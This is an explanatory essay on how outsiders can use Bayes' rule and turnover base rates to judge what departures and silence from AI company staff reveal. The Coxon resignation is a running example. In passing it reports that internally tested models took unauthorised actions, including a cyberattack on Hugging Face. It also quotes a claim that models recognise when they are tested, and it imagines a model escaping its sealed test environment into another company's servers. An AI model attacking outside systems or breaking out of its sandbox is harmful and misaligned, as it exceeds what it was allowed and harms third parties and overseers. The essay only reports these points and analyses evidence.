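# Inferring what AI company insiders know from departures and silence

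## What outsiders cannot see at AI companies, and the signs they read

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). These companies publish only part of what they know about their systems, so journalists, investors, officials and rival researchers try to infer the rest from the behaviour of insiders, meaning current or former employees, executives and directors with access to unpublished information. When a researcher resigns or a chief executive is suddenly removed, outsiders ask what happened inside the company that has not been made public.

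One example is the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, the researcher announced on social media that he was leaving over irresponsible AI development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, published the next day. The article closed with a "bottom line" that Coxon was one of several people who had "seen AI's peak capabilities up close" and were warning that what they saw could end humanity. Headlines elsewhere also focused on what he had seen. The Information's was *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. The full headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he quit in alarm at what he saw in three years at the lab, although he had spent only four months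 at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI.

Anyone who trains models at Anthropic has seen things that outsiders have not, so it is fairly safe to infer that Coxon had too. The inference that something specific he saw made him leave is more doubtful. His own account suggests a different reason, at least in part. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

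### What the companies keep to themselves

The biggest things outsiders cannot see are the models. A training run adjusts a program until it predicts text well, and a second stage rewards the resulting model for solving problems and behaving as its makers intend. Outsiders do not know that a run has started unless the company tells them. When it ends, the company usually uses the model internally before releasing it.

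*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one used for "privileged" tasks that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing the code that trains the next model. This includes models that the public can also use. Other researchers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use, and those are the ones outsiders have to guess about. The paper lists questions for developers to answer, which outsiders can now only guess at: how the internal models differ from the public ones, what share of the company's computing goes to them, whether they work for seconds or for days without human steering, how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees have access.

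Companies also hold back test results, including pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training. Researchers use it to forecast how strong a model will be. When Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December 2026, in answer to a similar release by OpenAI, he noted that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outside evaluators who are given access may also be unable to publish what they see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic in the autumn to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that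 METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who had seen it were unsure how to put it together.

In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Hugging Face could disclose the attack, but when a model breaks a rule on its developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it. Disputes among directors are even harder to see, because a board meets in private and may give only a general reason for a decision, as OpenAI's did when it removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

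Most of this secrecy has ordinary explanations. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help an attacker get around them, and that news of a company shifting its computing towards internal use might push rivals to do the same. Because these companies all withhold something all the time, secrecy alone is not a sign of trouble.

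AI companies now disclose more, but they still choose much of what they disclose. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used". Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should report or make public about internal deployments. In November, Anthropic's chief executive reported that the company had begun to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in the company's own long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

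### How far the public models lag behind

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on September 3, 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Nolan reported that five days later, while briefing reporters on a mathematical result, OpenAI said it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. The new model had therefore been in training for six days when the public first got Astra. OpenAI's description of the new model calls for some caution, because a claim about a model eleven days into training is partly a forecast and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

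The evidence from December is firmer. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, identified three points labeled "internal models" at the end of Anthropic's newly published charts. The models dated from August, September and November 2026, and Anthropic had released none of them. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased November model.

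Outsiders have learned some of what these unreleased models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described models far more powerful than the public ones, and an argument inside both companies over whether to release them at all. Anonymous sources may exaggerate, but there was also evidence that outsiders could read for themselves. By then, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years.

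*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, estimates that companies use new models internally for "weeks or months" before release. It also gives the best single figure for a recent model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities and was available to staff for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the period at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI reported six months of safety work on an earlier model, GPT-4, before releasing it, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have had a period of internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which gives no lengths. Anthropic's August model had gone unreleased for at least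 three months when the company put it on the chart.

The lag can grow at short notice. On November 30, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks to build better safeguards, and for longer if its progress by January did not satisfy the company. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model, so insiders at the same company can have very different knowledge of it. An engineer who resigns in December may never have used the model that outsiders assume prompted her resignation.

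Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag hides twice as much of it. Patel also argues that releasing a model slows research, because the company has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, bring in its lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model on tasks its own researchers do not need, such as slide design. He thinks the leading company will come to value reaching superintelligence first above the income from one more product. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and only a fifth expected public release, though the sample is small. Patel may also underrate the pressure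 to release models for revenue, since Anthropic sold shares on the stock market this autumn and new shareholders tend to want sales. Even if the gap between models widens, the gap in knowledge need not, because a company can keep a model internal and still publish its test scores, as Anthropic did in December.

### Departures, upheavals and silences

Outsiders cannot see the models, so they watch the staff for three signs. They notice departures most often. The second sign is a sudden change of leadership, when a board removes a chief executive or several senior people leave at once. The third is silence or a guarded statement, when an insider who would be expected to speak says nothing or answers a slightly different question. When Axios put its sources' fears to the companies in November, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases,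 and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". As Mills quoted or summarised them, neither reply confirmed or denied that many employees thought the newest models unfit for release.

Any of these signs may lead outsiders to infer a capability (the company has a model that can do something nobody expects), a danger (a model has done harm, or could), or misconduct (someone in charge has broken a rule or a promise). Axios's line about Coxon combined capability and danger. The three come to light differently, so it helps to ask which one a rumour concerns. Companies don't announce misconduct, but they like to show off capabilities, so guesses about capabilities are often settled within months. OpenAI, for example, kept its August training run quiet for eleven days.

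Outsiders pay particular attention to safety teams, which test models for dangerous abilities, monitor what the models do, and work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. At Anthropic, for instance, Evan Hubinger leads the work on alignment science and Samuel Marks leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. Watching these teams makes some sense because their members are more likely than salespeople to see a worrying test result early. They are also more likely to have taken the job because they were already worried.

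Pay can also affect when people leave. Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them gradually on a set schedule. Suppose a company promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years, 100 for each month worked, but none vest until the end of the sixth month. If she quits after four months, she gets nothing. After six months she owns 600, and after two years she owns 2,400 and gives up the other 2,400 by leaving. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay six months before their stock vests and that he had left after four, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. The shares can be worth a great deal. In September Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a stock-market value close to $2 trillion. Vesting dates therefore give people a reason to stay until a certain day and leave soon after it, whatever they think of the models.

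### Hidden fact or insider judgement

Imagine that a newspaper reports three resignations from one company's safety team in a single week.

Ana ran overnight tests on an unreleased model. One morning she saw in the logs that it had escaped its sealed test environment and got into another company's servers. Her managers decided to tell nobody, and she quit. Ben sat two desks away and never heard about it. He had read the company's public risk reports and put the chance of a catastrophe at one in five, while his manager put it at one in fifty. He quit because he no longer wanted to help. Chloe quit to move to Lisbon after her shares vested.

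Three employees might leave an AI company for different reasons. Ana leaves over a hidden fact, something insiders know and outsiders do not. Ben leaves over an insider judgement, an opinion about facts that may already be public. Chloe leaves for an unrelated reason. If all three post the same polite note about how much they learned from their colleagues, outsiders cannot tell their reasons apart and will probably assume that all three left over a hidden fact.

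Ben's resignation is still some evidence, since he may understand the public reports better than most people who read them. But an outsider can ask him for his argument and check it without guessing what he saw. Hubinger, one of several people inside Anthropic who defended Coxon's warning, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent. Nolan compared that figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Those researchers answered four years before the models of 2026 existed. Hubinger may well have seen things inside Anthropic that moved his estimate, but someone could reach a similar estimate without seeing them.

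Real cases are seldom as clear as Ana's or Chloe's. Someone can be uneasy for a year over publicly known facts, then see a bad test result, reach a vesting date, and leave, all within a week. A fact can also go from hidden to public while people argue about it. An OpenAI employee who resigned over the new training run on September 1 would have been acting on hidden information, but by September 9 resigning for the same reason would have expressed an opinion on public news.

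## How much a departure should change a belief

Outsiders who cannot tell whether a safety researcher left over a hidden fact can still estimate how much more suspicious her departure should make them. They need to estimate how likely such a fact seemed before she left, how likely she would be to leave if it existed, and how likely she would be to leave if it didn't. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines these estimates into an updated probability that the hidden fact exists.

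### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company is hiding a dangerous test result. He is watching Farah, one of its senior safety researchers, and estimates that her probability of leaving in a given quarter is 0.6 if the company is hiding such a result and 0.4 if it is not. She leaves in March.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9. *Bayes’ rule*, part of a forensic text from the University of Dundee, gives the rule in this form:

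posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the journalist's odds before the news, 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if his suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Here it is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, his odds after the news, of 1.5 to 9. That equals 1 to 6, or a probability of 14.3 percent.

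Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 100 companies like this one, ten are hiding a dangerous result, and six of those ten lose their researcher during the quarter. The other 90 are hiding nothing, and 36 of them lose theirs. Six of the 42 departures are therefore from companies hiding a dangerous result, so if Farah leaves, the chance that her company is hiding one is about 14 percent. The journalist could easily mistake this for 60 percent, which is the chance that Farah leaves if her company is hiding a dangerous result.

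Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four healthy ones, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so a positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 percent, and the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick. The likelihood ratio for Farah's departure is half as large, at 1.5.

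Farah's departure is weak evidence because she was quite likely to leave anyway. If the probability of her leaving a company with nothing to hide were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the ratio would be 6 and the journalist's belief would rise to 40 percent. A good estimate of the ratio therefore depends on real turnover rates at AI companies and on what researchers do when they find something alarming, since some stay to fix it. If Farah were inclined to stay, with a 0.3 chance of leaving a company that had a dangerous result and a 0.4 chance otherwise, her departure would be mildly reassuring and the journalist's belief would fall to 7.7 percent.

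### A quarter without a departure

The journalist also learns something if Farah stays, although nobody writes articles about researchers who stay. With the original numbers, the probability of Farah staying is 0.4 if the company is hiding something and 0.6 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is two thirds. The odds that the company is hiding something fall from 1:9 to 2:27, which lowers the journalist's belief from 10 percent to 6.9 percent.

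The possible rise and the possible fall balance. Before the quarter began, he expected Farah to leave with probability 0.42 (the 42 departures among 100 companies) and to stay with probability 0.58. Weight each later belief by its chance of coming about, and 0.42 × 14.3 percent plus 0.58 × 6.9 percent comes to 10 percent, where he started. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named the general law after which he titled the post. With H for the suspicion and E for the departure:

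P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

P(H|E) means the probability of H once E has happened. The proof is that the suspicion can be true with Farah leaving or with her staying, and the probabilities of these two cases add up to the probability that the suspicion is true. So if one outcome would raise a belief, the opposite outcome must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Someone who is almost certain that a departure is coming can learn very little when it comes, but should change his mind a good deal if it doesn't.

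Yudkowsky uses witch trials as an example of people violating the law of conservation of expected evidence. In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and also a good life, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. Spee could see the pattern because he had met many accused women. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one argument from each pair, and might have found it reasonable. Earl Warren made the same mistake in 1942 when he argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself ominous.

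People who suspect an AI company of hiding a danger can treat anything its employees do as confirmation. If a researcher leaves, she must have seen something, and if her colleague stays, he must be waiting for his shares to vest. If a third employee warns the public, that confirms the danger, and if a fourth keeps quiet, the company must have gagged him. Each of these readings could be right about a particular person, but someone who would have accepted all of them has learned nothing about the company from any of them. People can check for this by deciding, before the news arrives, what an employee could do that would make the suspicion *less* likely. The same applies to a company's defenders. If they would blame any resignation on burnout or publicity-seeking, they can't count a year without resignations in the company's favour.

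The law allows both a quiet exit and a loud exit to raise the journalist's suspicion, as long as staying lowers it.

Coxon's resignation shows that the views of employees who stay can also be evidence. Fortune (2026) noted that several researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years. When Coxon resigned, people still employed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, adds that a substantial group of employees at frontier companies share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. This agreement is strong evidence that insiders are worried, but mild evidence against the suspicion that Coxon left because of a particular secret. If many people hold his views and stay, the views alone aren't enough to make someone leave, but holding them doesn't require knowing a secret either. Coxon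 may have been more willing than the others to give up his job.

### A second departure

In April, Farah's colleague Goran leaves too. If the two decided to leave independently, the journalist can multiply the odds by 1.5 again. The odds become 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, and his belief rises to 20 percent.

Now suppose that a rival company has been recruiting the whole team. Once Farah has gone, Goran will probably follow her whether or not their old employer is hiding a dangerous result. If the probability that he leaves is, say, 0.77 with a dangerous result and 0.70 without one, his departure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The odds become 1.65 to 9 and the belief 15.5 percent, barely higher than after Farah left. Even that may be too high, because the rival's offer probably contributed to Farah's exit as well.

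The error from treating departures as independent grows with each departure. Six departures that each carry an independent likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the journalist's probability from 10 percent to 56 percent. If the first has a ratio of 1.5 and the other five have 1.1 each, it should rise only to 21 percent. An article that lists six people who have left a safety team looks equally damning in both cases.

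A shared cause can also make a second departure stronger evidence. If Farah and Goran had read the same alarming log, and no rival was hiring, Goran might have a 0.9 probability of following her out of a company with a secret and only a 0.4 probability of leaving one without. The ratio for his departure would be 2.25, and the two departures together would bring the belief to 27 percent. So it matters whether the shared cause would have existed without a secret, as a rival's recruiting drive, a vesting date, a reorganisation or an unpopular new manager would have.

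Outsiders can also read about the same resignation several times. The Coxon story in Fortune came from the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies many outlets. A reader who saw it in three places may have felt they had three pieces of evidence when they had one.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested how well people allow for such repetition. They paid participants to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. In one round the true number was 4,698, and four computers produced independent estimates: 1,608, 7,240, 4,866 and 5,526. One group saw all four, which average 4,810. The other group saw the first computer's 1,608, followed by 4,424, 3,237 and 3,567, which are the averages of 1,608 with each of the other estimates. Participants in that group could undo the averaging to recover the original estimates, but anyone who simply averaged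 the four numbers they saw got 3,209, because all four included the first computer's low estimate.

The participants knew how the computers had produced the messages, and many still double-counted the overlapping information. On a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means none, Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0.68 in the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 in the other. With higher payments, the median for overlapping messages was still 0.65. The error almost disappeared when people had only two messages to combine, and most people also avoided it when they had worked with both kinds of messages and could notice the difference. The main difficulty was noticing the overlap, since most participants could do the sums. Newspaper readers have a harder task, because nobody gives them a diagram of who talked to whom.

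A widely publicized resignation also prompts other people to make statements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the following days. The calls are some evidence of what the executives think, or what they want the public to believe they think. But they are poor evidence of a secret at Anthropic, because the uproar gave every chief executive a reason to speak whether or not there was a secret.

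### The exits that make the news

The journalist in the example so far knew whom to watch before anyone resigned. Most people first hear of a researcher when she resigns, and this changes the calculation a lot.

Suppose the company has five senior safety researchers, each with the same chances of leaving as Farah and each deciding independently. A newspaper reports that "a senior safety researcher" has left, as it would whenever at least one of them did. The probability of that headline is 99 percent if the company is hiding a dangerous result and 92 percent if it is not. The ratio is 1.07, so a reader who began at 10 percent should move to 10.7 percent. If the reader also learned that the other four had stayed, the belief should fall to 3.2 percent, because four people staying is stronger evidence than one person leaving.

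*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky) illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, but the listener doesn't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the announcement favours a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker announces every head and never mentions tails, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, and the same announcement favours a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) returns to the example to show how someone who never says anything false can still mislead.

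News about AI companies can miss people who leave over their concerns without saying so publicly at the time. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026, shortly before Coxon, partly after losing confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explained the decision publicly about three months later. An outsider counting worried departures in September would have counted Coxon and missed Zarkesh. Missing quiet exits can make the count too low, while forgetting the people who stayed can make it seem too alarming, and these errors don't reliably cancel out.

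How much attention a resignation gets depends partly on the audience. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote that Coxon's resignation looked like "a fairly innocuous event", similar to earlier ones that had gone largely unnoticed. He thinks it spread because the public was already uneasy after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an OpenAI system produced a breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. By the next day, according to Mills, the post had more than 115 million views. The view count measures public interest in AI risk, and it should not make anyone more confident about what Coxon had seen than 200 views would have.

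People tend to forget what the news leaves out. Enke (2020) points out in *What You See Is All There Is* that newspapers report terror attacks but never run headlines about days without one. In his experiment, participants tried to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that fitted their guess and left out most of those that did not. Suppose a participant saw 130, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, and draws below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110.

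The participants knew how the computer chose, and Enke tested them on it before they began. A substantial fraction still averaged the numbers on the screen. When he added a reminder to think about the numbers they could not see, the error shrank by about half, so for many people the missing numbers had not come to mind. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of this neglect, in an investment game where players learned from the outcomes of others. Readers of resignation stories can remind themselves in the same way by asking how many people on the team stayed and how many left silently.

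### What the leaver says

A specific statement can change a belief far more than the departure itself. Suppose that as Farah leaves, she tells the journalist, "I saw a test result that the company is hiding, and it is dangerous." Perhaps one in five people leaving would say this if it were true, and perhaps one in a hundred would say it if it were false, out of error, exaggeration or spite. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying that by the departure's ratio of 1.5 gives 30, which raises the journalist's belief from 10 percent to 77 percent. The departure alone would have raised it to 14.3 percent.

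Much depends on how often people make such claims falsely. If one leaver in ten would make a false claim, the statement's ratio is only 2 and the belief ends at 25 percent. Specific details make a claim more credible. When Farah names the model, the test and the week, her former colleagues can more easily contradict her, so someone making it up would usually stay vague.

A leaver's explanation can also remove the suspicion that her exit raised. Farah might say that she disagreed with the company's strategy and had seen nothing it was hiding. Suppose that three leavers in ten would say this when there is no secret, and one in ten would say it even when there is one, perhaps because a contract forbids them to say more. The combined ratio for leaving and giving that explanation is 0.5, and the belief falls to 5.3 percent, lower than before she left.

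Some of Coxon's claims were specific enough for outsiders to check. His post said that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and some of his colleagues publicly agreed. He told Mills that models know when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which other employees and outside testers can confirm or deny. But he did not describe a test result that Anthropic was hiding. His resignation should therefore have considerably raised outsiders' confidence that insiders are frightened, and raised their confidence that Anthropic had a secret much less.

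Zarkesh's letter also gives reasons that outsiders can examine. Zarkesh argues that people who trust only their own company to build AI safely will find it easy to justify giving up safety commitments to stay ahead. One example, Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, was already public. Zarkesh adds that some of the doubts hardened only after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, so part of what reads as an insider's verdict formed outside the company. The argument may well be right, but it is an insider's judgement and hardly changes the odds that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous result in August.

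### When a weak sign is worth acting on

Resignations are still some evidence, even though people leave jobs constantly, the press picks the dramatic cases, and Coxon had lined up a newspaper in advance. Each of these points lowers the likelihood ratio, but not all the way to 1. Yudkowsky, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. Lambert considers it normal to arrange coverage before an announcement like Coxon's, and believes that Coxon acted in good faith. The arrangement helps explain why so many people heard the warning, but doesn't settle whether the warning was true.

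A small change in a belief can also change a decision. Suppose a regulator could inspect the company's test records for $12 million, and that finding a hidden dangerous result in time would prevent $100 million of damage. If the chance that the company is hiding such a result is 10 percent, the inspection prevents $10 million of damage on average, which is less than it costs. Farah's departure raises the chance to 14.3 percent and the average damage prevented to $14.3 million, which justifies the inspection even though the odds are still six to one that the company is hiding nothing.

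This argument works best when the decision was already close. If the damage at stake were $10 billion, the inspection would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.12 percent, so the regulator should inspect whether or not Farah leaves. People who cite an enormous danger to justify acting on a resignation have usually made a case for regular inspections, whether or not anyone resigns. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed are closer to regular inspections, since they can look at the company's work even when nobody quits.

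Weak signs are still useful for deciding where to look first. If the regulator oversees many similar companies and can inspect only one this quarter, it should choose one where someone in Farah's position has just resigned over one where that person has stayed, because the chance of finding something is about twice as high (14.3 percent against 6.9). An inspection that finds nothing costs some money and takes some of the company's time. An accusation is harder to take back, and a newspaper that accused a company of hiding a dangerous result after every such resignation would be wrong six times out of seven.

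## How often people leave AI companies anyway

In the Farah example, the journalist estimated a 40 percent chance that Farah would leave in a single quarter even if the company had nothing to hide. Real employees of AI companies leave much less often. The best public figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that follows careers through online profiles. It found that the two-year retention rate, the share of new hires still at the company two years after joining, was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

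A yearly departure rate is easier to work with. If a fraction d of the staff leaves each year, the fraction remaining after two years is (1 − d)², so

d = 1 − √(two-year retention)

At OpenAI, 67 percent of recruits remain after two years. The square root of 0.67 is about 0.82, so about 18 percent leave each year. The same calculation gives about 11 percent a year at Anthropic, 12 percent at DeepMind and 20 percent at Meta. These figures can serve as base rates, or estimates of how often people leave when nothing unusual is happening, although a few of the people counted may have left because of something unusual.

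At an annual turnover rate of 18 percent, an employee has about a 5 percent chance of leaving in any one quarter. Farah's departure would then be less likely than the journalist assumed, but not necessarily better evidence of a hidden dangerous result. If such a result would raise her chance of leaving from 5 percent to 10 percent, the likelihood ratio is 2, and her departure would raise a 10 percent suspicion that the result exists to 18 percent. If it would raise her chance of leaving to 40 percent, the ratio is 8, and the suspicion would rise to 47 percent. Turnover data can provide the 5 percent figure, but not her chance of leaving if there were a dangerous result.

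A reader learns nothing from hearing only that someone has resigned, because people leave companies of this size every week. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information, put the company's staff at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. At 18 percent a year, about 800 of them leave annually, or more than two a day. Palazzolo's *Anthropic* put that company's staff at around 3,000 in May. At 11 percent a year, about six people leave Anthropic in an ordinary week, and probably about that many left in the week that Jacob Coxon did.

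### Limits of the retention figures

The Anthropic figure covers only employees who joined between 2021, when the company opened, and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the group probably numbered around a hundred. Luck alone could move the retention rate of a group that small by eight points either way, so the two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind means little. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had 375 employees in February 2023, is probably real.

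People also write their own profiles, so someone who leaves and never updates hers still counts as an employee, which makes retention look better than it is. This may inflate DeepMind's retention in particular. Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some DeepMind researchers reportedly have contracts that keep them from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they stop work, on full salary. They might not list a new employer until that period ends.

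The figures don't separate people who quit from people the company dismissed, and the Meta figure covers the whole of Meta, because its AI staff have no separate company page. The conversion to yearly rates also assumes that people are as likely to leave in their first year as in their second, which is probably untrue where shares vest on a set date.

The data are also old. Anthropic has grown about tenfold since the end of 2023, and a company of 3,000 may keep its staff better or worse than a company of 300 did. The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), has no new retention rates for AI companies, but it puts the yearly departure rate at large technology companies at about 9 percent for engineers and about 13 percent for sales and design staff. Meta is one of those large companies, but its 20 percent covers recent recruits in every kind of job during a period of mass layoffs, while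 the 9 percent covers engineers of any tenure. Departure rates for recent recruits are also a poor guide to how likely a researcher who has stayed for eight years is to leave.

### Joiners and leavers at DeepMind

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent numbers from Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. At DeepMind, the number of people who joined for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 this ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

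The sixfold fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures shows that its technical staff is growing more slowly relative to its losses, but not how much of the change comes from people leaving. A laboratory that hires 600 people and loses 50 has a ratio of 12. If it hires only 100 the next year and again loses 50, the ratio drops to 2 with no rise in departures.

Combined with growth rates, the ratios allow a rough check on SignalFire's data. Zeki found that OpenAI's technical staff has grown by about 97 percent a year. If 100 people grow to 197 in a year, and 5.7 join for each one who leaves, then about 118 joined and 21 left. That is about 14 percent of the average number employed during the year. The same calculation for Anthropic, with growth of 152 percent and a ratio of 22, gives about 4 percent. These estimates assume 2025 was a typical year for growth, which it may not have been,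 but they agree with SignalFire's data that the rate is lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's true rate among technical staff may be well below 11 percent. If so, a resignation there is more unusual than one at OpenAI.

Zeki also found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have since left DeepMind, whose system for predicting the shapes of proteins the paper described. Nolan called these heavy losses. But the paper appeared in 2021, and at the 12 percent annual departure rate implied by SignalFire, a group of 29 would lose about 13 people in five years. The departures may still hurt DeepMind's science, but they don't suggest that something unusual drove the authors out.

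### Clusters that arise by chance

Outsiders tend to notice departures when several come close together. Suppose a company has a safety team of 30, refills every post, and loses people at 18 percent a year. It should expect 5.4 departures a year, or 0.45 a month. If each person decides independently, the Poisson formula, which gives the chances of different counts of random events, puts the chance of k departures in a month at

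P(k) = e^(−0.45) × 0.45^k ÷ k!

The probability is 63.8 percent for no departures, 28.7 percent for one and 6.5 percent for two, which leaves about 1 percent for three or more. A journalist who sees three people leave the team in March might think such a rare event needs a special explanation.

But three departures in June would have struck him just as much. The chance of at least one such month in a year is 1 − 0.989¹², or about 12 percent. If he follows four companies with teams like this one, the chance that at least one of them has such a month in a year is about 40 percent, so he can expect to write this story every two or three years even if ordinary turnover explains all the departures.

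| Company | Two-year retention | Leave per year | Expected departures from a team of 30 | Chance of a month with three or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 3.2 | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 3.5 | 4% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.4 | 12% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 6.0 | 16% |

The same cluster is about four times as surprising at Anthropic as at OpenAI, if the retention figures are right.

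Even 12 percent is too low for most real stories, because it counts only departures within the same calendar month. Three departures on March 20, April 2 and April 11 would look just as alarming. If any 30-day span counts, the chance rises to about 25 percent a year for one OpenAI-like team and about 70 percent for at least one of four such teams. Three resignations in a single calendar week, like those of Ana, Ben and Chloe, would be much rarer, with a chance of about 1 percent a year for one such team.

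People don't decide independently, either. Suppose the same 5.4 departures all fall in the four months that follow quarterly vesting dates. Each of those months would average 1.35 departures, and there would be a 49 percent chance of three or more in at least one of them. Departures also cluster when friends leave together. Three of the people running Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, went to Meta, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

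### Executives and founders

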